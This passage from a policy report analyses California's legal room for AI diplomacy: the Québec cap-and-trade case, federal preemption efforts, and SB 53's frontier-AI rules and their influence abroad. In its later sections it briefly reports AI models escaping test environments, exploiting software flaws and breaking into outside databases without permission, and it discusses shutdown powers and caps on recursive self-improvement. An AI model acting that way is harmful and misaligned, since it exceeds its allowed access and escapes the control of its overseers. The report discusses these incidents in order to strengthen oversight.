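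The first Trump administration sued in October 2019, arguing that the agreement was a treaty, or at least a compact made without Congress's consent, and that it violated the limits on state involvement in foreign commerce and foreign affairs. California answered that the document only recorded an intention to cooperate. It also pointed to the agreements that states routinely make with foreign provinces, according to Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit* (2020).

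Judge William Shubb ruled for California on both the Treaty Clause and the Compact Clause in March 2020. He wrote that treaties in the constitutional sense are political agreements, such as military alliances, transfers of sovereignty or grants of general commercial privileges, and that a link between two carbon markets was none of these. On the Compact Clause, he applied the *U.S. Steel* test and four signs of a compact from *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), a case about regional banking laws.

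| Question | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| Does the agreement need action by both sides to take effect? | No. Each programme could run alone, and the agreement required no new laws. |
| Does it apply only to one region? | No. Governments elsewhere could join. |
| Does a joint body regulate? | No. A non-profit company ran auctions and tracked permits, without any policymaking power. |
| Does it prevent either side from changing its rules or leaving? | No. California had changed its rules more than five times without consulting Québec, and Ontario had left. |
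| Does it give California a power it would otherwise lack? | No. The state could already regulate emissions. |

The agreement required the written consent of all parties to terminate it, and the Justice Department argued that the money at stake made leaving unrealistic. Shubb gave more weight to California's legal power to repeal its own regulations.

The administration then argued that California had no right to what it called an independent foreign policy on emissions, according to Legal Planet's *Trump Administration's Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020). It dropped the foreign commerce claim because it largely duplicated this one. Judge Shubb rejected this argument too in a second ruling that July, the Eastern District of California's *United States of America v. State of California* (2020). President Trump had said he was leaving the Paris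 Agreement to negotiate a better deal, but Shubb found that an intention to negotiate was not yet a policy that a state law could contradict.

The result was closer on field preemption. Shubb found that California had gone beyond traditional state responsibilities, because its climate law was meant to encourage other countries to act and its regulations had created an international market. California won only because the government could not show that the market had hampered any negotiation. He accepted that foreign governments might come to prefer dealing with California over Washington, but there was no evidence that any had.

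Shubb dismissed governors' speeches as political hyperbole but relied on the ambitions written into the statute. California would therefore be safer describing an AI law as protection for its own residents than as a model for the world.

The Trump administration appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case (Mindock, 2021, *Biden Admin. Drops Challenge To Calif.'s Cap-And-Trade Deal*). The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal by agreement in a one-page order, *United States of America v. State of California* (2021). No appeals court therefore ruled on Shubb's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

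### Three hypothetical AI instruments

A California agency might sign a non-binding MOU with a foreign AI safety institute to share test methods and incident reports. Because the institute would belong to a national government rather than a province like Québec, the clause's reference to a "foreign Power" would plainly apply. The MOU should still be lawful without Congress's consent, because it would bind neither side and give California no power to collect anything new. A challenger might argue that exchanges with a foreign testing body are not traditional state business, but would also need to show real interference, such as disruption of a federal negotiation. Officials would have to be more careful about what they sent, because an MOU cannot exempt technical information from federal export controls or release the state from its duties to keep companies' secrets.

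A binding deal to recognise each other's model audits would be much riskier. If the deal exempted developers that passed one side's audit from the other's, had a joint board approve the auditors and bound both governments for five years, California would probably need Congress's consent. Such a deal would depend on action by both sides, give the board regulatory power and take away the state's freedom to withdraw. Shared auditing alone is not the problem, since the states in *U.S. Steel* had a commission that audited companies for them, and California could decide on its own to accept foreign audits. The Justice Department might even call the deal a treaty, though relief from a second audit is much narrower than general commercial privileges.

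California could get most of the benefit by copying the Québec design. Each government would pass its own law accepting audits that met its standards and would keep the right to repeal that law. The two would agree only to consult each other. Companies would be less certain that the arrangement would last, and a later federal treaty on AI audits could override it.

A ban on state purchases of models from a named country would involve no agreement, so neither clause would apply. The obvious precedent is *Crosby*, in which Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Massachusetts was punishing those companies, but California could say it was protecting its own computers and data from a product it considered unsafe. That would give California a stronger claim to be exercising a traditional state responsibility, especially if it could point to tests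 of the models. The claim would weaken if legislators justified the ban by condemning the country's government, as Oregon's judges had condemned foreign governments in *Zschernig*.

The legality of a ban would also depend on federal policy towards the country. If Congress had given the president discretion over trade in that country's AI models, a flat state ban could conflict with federal policy even if both governments had the same aim, as Massachusetts's law on Burma did. California would answer a foreign commerce challenge by arguing that a state acting as a buyer may choose its suppliers. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for trade between states but has not settled how far it extends to foreign trade. A rule that excluded any model failing a security test, wherever its developer was based, would avoid most of these problems.

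### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

Courts developed these doctrines in cases about sanctions, inheritances and insurance claims. The second Trump administration has mostly used other means against state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium in July 2025, but Republicans circulated preemption language again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress had passed no such law when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

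The order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which lists three grounds for suing: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". In November, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described a different task force in the department, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

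Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the executive order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. The department's intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

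No court ruled on the merits. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notifying people. The lawsuit may have hastened this, but Polis had complained about the original law long before the suit. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

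In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, has said that the president has no authority to do so by executive order either.

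Butler is right that an executive order cannot simply repeal a state statute. It is less clear whether the order's policy of maintaining American "global AI dominance" could count as foreign policy of the kind that defeated California in *Garamendi*. Shubb accepted that an express executive policy can sometimes preempt state law, but he required the policy to be clear. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's court procedures, even to carry out an international court's judgment. It also treated *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about settling claims with foreign governments. An order about the burden of domestic regulation seems very different from those settlements, though the courts have yet to decide the point.

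Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an overview of these efforts published on 29 November, mentions no federal suit against California. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January. The case against Colorado would be hard to reuse against SB 53 because that case attacked rules about race and sex discrimination. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rest on interstate commerce.

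Congress has much clearer power to displace state law, and the bills before it have become narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

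Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bar also covers cities and other local governments, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, the two representatives presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

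The bill would let states keep their general laws, their rules for organisations and people that use AI, their protections for minors, and control of their own purchasing. California could therefore still sign an MOU with a foreign safety institute and decide which models its agencies buy. But it could not create a new audit requirement for frontier developers, so it would have less to offer a foreign government that wanted mutual recognition.

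On 19 November Trahan published a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum standard. States could keep laws more protective than the federal act, but the act would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for Trahan's approach, but the new Congress will need a new bill.

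## California's frontier AI laws as a source of influence abroad

Unless Congress overrides its laws, California can affect AI abroad without foreign partners by regulating the companies that build the models. Its memorandums with Denmark and the UK are not binding and barely mention AI, while SB 53, its law on frontier models, carries fines and covers companies with customers around the world. Most of the state's influence on global AI governance therefore comes from regulation. It is harder to establish how much foreign governments have borrowed from its laws. So far, there is much better evidence of borrowing by New York and Illinois than by any foreign country.

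### How California's rules spread

The California effect is the spread of the state's stricter rules beyond its borders. It begins with companies that need to stay in the Californian market. They can make one version of a product for California and another for everywhere else, or a single version that meets the stricter rule. If the single version is cheaper, the rule spreads without any other government acting. These companies then have a reason to want their competitors to bear the same costs, so they may stop opposing similar laws elsewhere. Other legislatures can also copy a law that large companies already follow.

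Privacy law is the usual example of California's influence. After the state passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, many firms built their products to that standard instead of making separate versions for the other 49 states, according to a Gulf Today opinion piece, *AI needs rules and states can’t be forced to wait* (2026). *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025), a paper for Carnegie California, counts at least nineteen states that have since passed comprehensive privacy laws. But Kohler also points out that the rules on automated decisions in many of these laws echo the European Union's privacy regulation. A rule that seems to come from California may therefore have originated in the EU, and the same problem arises with AI.

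California has an extra advantage in AI because so many of the developers are there. The James Madison Institute, which opposes state regulation of AI, complained that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have set national policy for this reason. Developers also train a model once and sell access to it everywhere, so a rule about how they test it before release affects foreign users too. But a duty to report accidents to a state agency does not necessarily keep foreign governments informed, because a company can comply without telling them anything.

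Kohler uses "technology federalism" to describe a broader pattern in which states act as "regulators of first resort" on new technologies while Congress is slow to legislate. One state may act first, or officials may work across state lines, as when James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, convened more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to discuss AI. Maroney's bill stalled in Connecticut but became the template for Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Kohler considers the pattern neither wholly good nor wholly bad. Writing in February 2025, before SB 53, he left open whether states could influence a global industry.

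### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most advanced models to take care not to cause catastrophic harm, write safety protocols and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have put duties on auditors and on the operators of large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

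The legislature passed SB 1047 despite fierce opposition, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he rejected the view that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

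Newsom then sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025, with Ian Klaus of Carnegie California among its writers. The report endorsed no particular bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures.

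Bommasani and colleagues argue for aligning standards partly because California would be making its choices while other states, the EU, the UK and China were starting to set standards for frontier AI. They say similar rules would cost developers less, and that a state can pursue them while still protecting its residents and leaving room for a comparable federal law. Their commercial argument is that safety failures could ruin the credibility of American AI just as other countries are deciding whose systems to adopt. They also hoped California would provide a blueprint beyond its borders, which is a different aim from alignment, since a state can align its rules with others by copying them.

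When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, he echoed the report's language and spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). The law's own findings describe California as the world leader in AI innovation, but they justify the rules by the need for evidence and public safety and state no aim of changing other countries' policies. Given Judge Shubb's ruling on California's climate law, the absence of such an aim should help the state in court.

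### What SB 53 requires

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The definitions don't require a developer to have its headquarters in California.

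A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The definition does not limit where the victims are, so a framework must also cover risks to people abroad. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

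Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they need not use any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

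The whistleblower rules bar developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

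Only the attorney general can sue large developers for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. If a company's commitments are vague, it will be hard to show that the company has broken them.

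SB 53 also overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore can't set its own rules of this kind, even though some of the world's most important AI companies are based there.

SB 53 requires fairly little on international standards. A framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", which leaves the choice of standards to the company. The state's Department of Technology must also consider thresholds used in international standards when it advises each year on updating the law's definitions. The law defers more to federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory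 Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds similar provisions in the New York and Illinois laws. SB 53 has no such provision for EU rules.

California and the EU ask AI developers to report different incidents, on different deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets four deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

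If a model broke into another company's database but injured nobody, a signatory of the EU code would probably have five days to report it. Under SB 53, the developer might not have to report it at all, unless the damage reached catastrophic levels or the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. This gap soon became a practical problem. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, ran an article with a headline saying that the law "didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks"; *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists the article among its sources.

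### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which its lawmakers modelled on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three laws rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes furthest because it requires annual independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

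The table uses CSIS's comparison of the rules.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Mandatory |
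| EU code of practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mandatory for signatories, with exceptions for models similar to a safe one or where no qualified evaluator is available |

California returned to AI auditing in 2026 with two laws, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent organisations to assess AI systems for developers that volunteer. The accreditation criteria are due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may treat the audit as relevant to liability but not conclusive. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence and reporting, but the registry does not start until 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

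On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order telling agencies to speed up work on both laws. He also wanted recommendations within about two months on mandatory verification, auditors embedded in AI companies, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown. He chose four outside experts to advise on the recommendations, including Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

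The recommendations, published on 18 November, call for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and for independent testers to check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a bill generally needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner.

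Newsom's position on AI regulation has changed considerably since he vetoed SB 1047. That bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but legislators left the requirement out of SB 53 after critics called it technically infeasible. In June 2026, CSIS concluded that the idea had lost support. It returned within months because models had escaped their test environments and people feared recursive self-improvement.

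A shutdown order could affect foreigners much more directly than anything in SB 53. Developers often serve customers in many countries with the same model, so a California order could cut off users in Europe or Asia, depending on how the law was written. Foreign governments that objected when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's models might object to this too. Foreign officials would want warning of a shutdown and a way to keep essential services running, which would give California a practical reason for AI diplomacy that it lacks today.

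### How much influence California has had abroad

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report published in November, is the most detailed study of SB 53 in operation and was written by people close to the law. It reports that in the year since the law passed, risks that had been hypothetical became documented: models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into external databases without permission. The report defends SB 53 as a critical first step and a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also calls on California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

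Klaus and Cuéllar worked on both this study and the 2025 report that led to the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The authors know the subject well, but they are not disinterested judges of whether the law works.

Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". This is clearly right about Illinois, but New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California's influence shows in the RAISE Act's final text, which replaced New York's own tests for which models to cover with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The Carnegie report makes a weaker claim about other countries, that their governments will face many of the same questions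 about testing and incidents.

No foreign government has clearly copied SB 53 so far. Policy researchers have noticed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the California and New York laws as early frameworks for responding to AI emergencies, but this is not evidence that Chinese officials have adopted them. The EU is also very unlikely to have copied SB 53, because it published its code of practice in July 2025, while California's bill was still changing.

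Companies provide better evidence, though it is ambiguous. Anthropic wrote a single compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", as the California effect would predict. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said its framework responded to SB 53 but also cited the EU code. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has set out the two sets of framework requirements together. When one document satisfies both, outsiders cannot easily tell which set led to a particular safeguard.

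Many of these safeguards are older than either set of rules. Anthropic has had a voluntary scaling policy since 2023, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers. The law adds a penalty for breaking them. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that companies can no longer quietly drop their commitments as competition grows. However, companies can still weaken their commitments if they publish the new framework and explain the change.

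CSIS also rejects a simple Brussels effect and thinks American and European rules evolved together. The compute threshold in most state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which European negotiators also used as a reference. Many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU code, while Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of another. This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that California leads and others follow. California still has a real part in this explanation, because its bills gave these experts and companies somewhere to test ideas that Congress would not take up.

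California may yet gain more influence abroad through federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress did so, foreign governments would deal with a national version of rules that California had helped to write, but the state would lose much of its power to change them.

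For now, SB 53 mainly gives foreign governments information. A Danish official, for example, can read an American developer's safety framework on the developer's website. The more sensitive material stays in the United States. The law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports, but not foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. California would probably have to amend SB 53 before it could promise the reports to a foreign AI safety institute. The state's existing agreements would also be an awkward way to share the reports, because investment and environmental officials run those agreements.

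### After Newsom

SB 53 and the two auditing laws will stay in force after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but the next governor could withdraw the September executive order or choose not to act on the November recommendations. If legislators turn those recommendations into bills, the new governor will decide whether to sign them. The state's non-binding foreign partnerships are more vulnerable to the change of governor.

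By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's thresholds. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services is to publish yearly, anonymised reports on safety incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Foreign regulators will be able to read all of these. If the incident reports are nearly empty after a year in which models broke into outside systems, other governments will have good reason to prefer the EU's broader definition of an incident.
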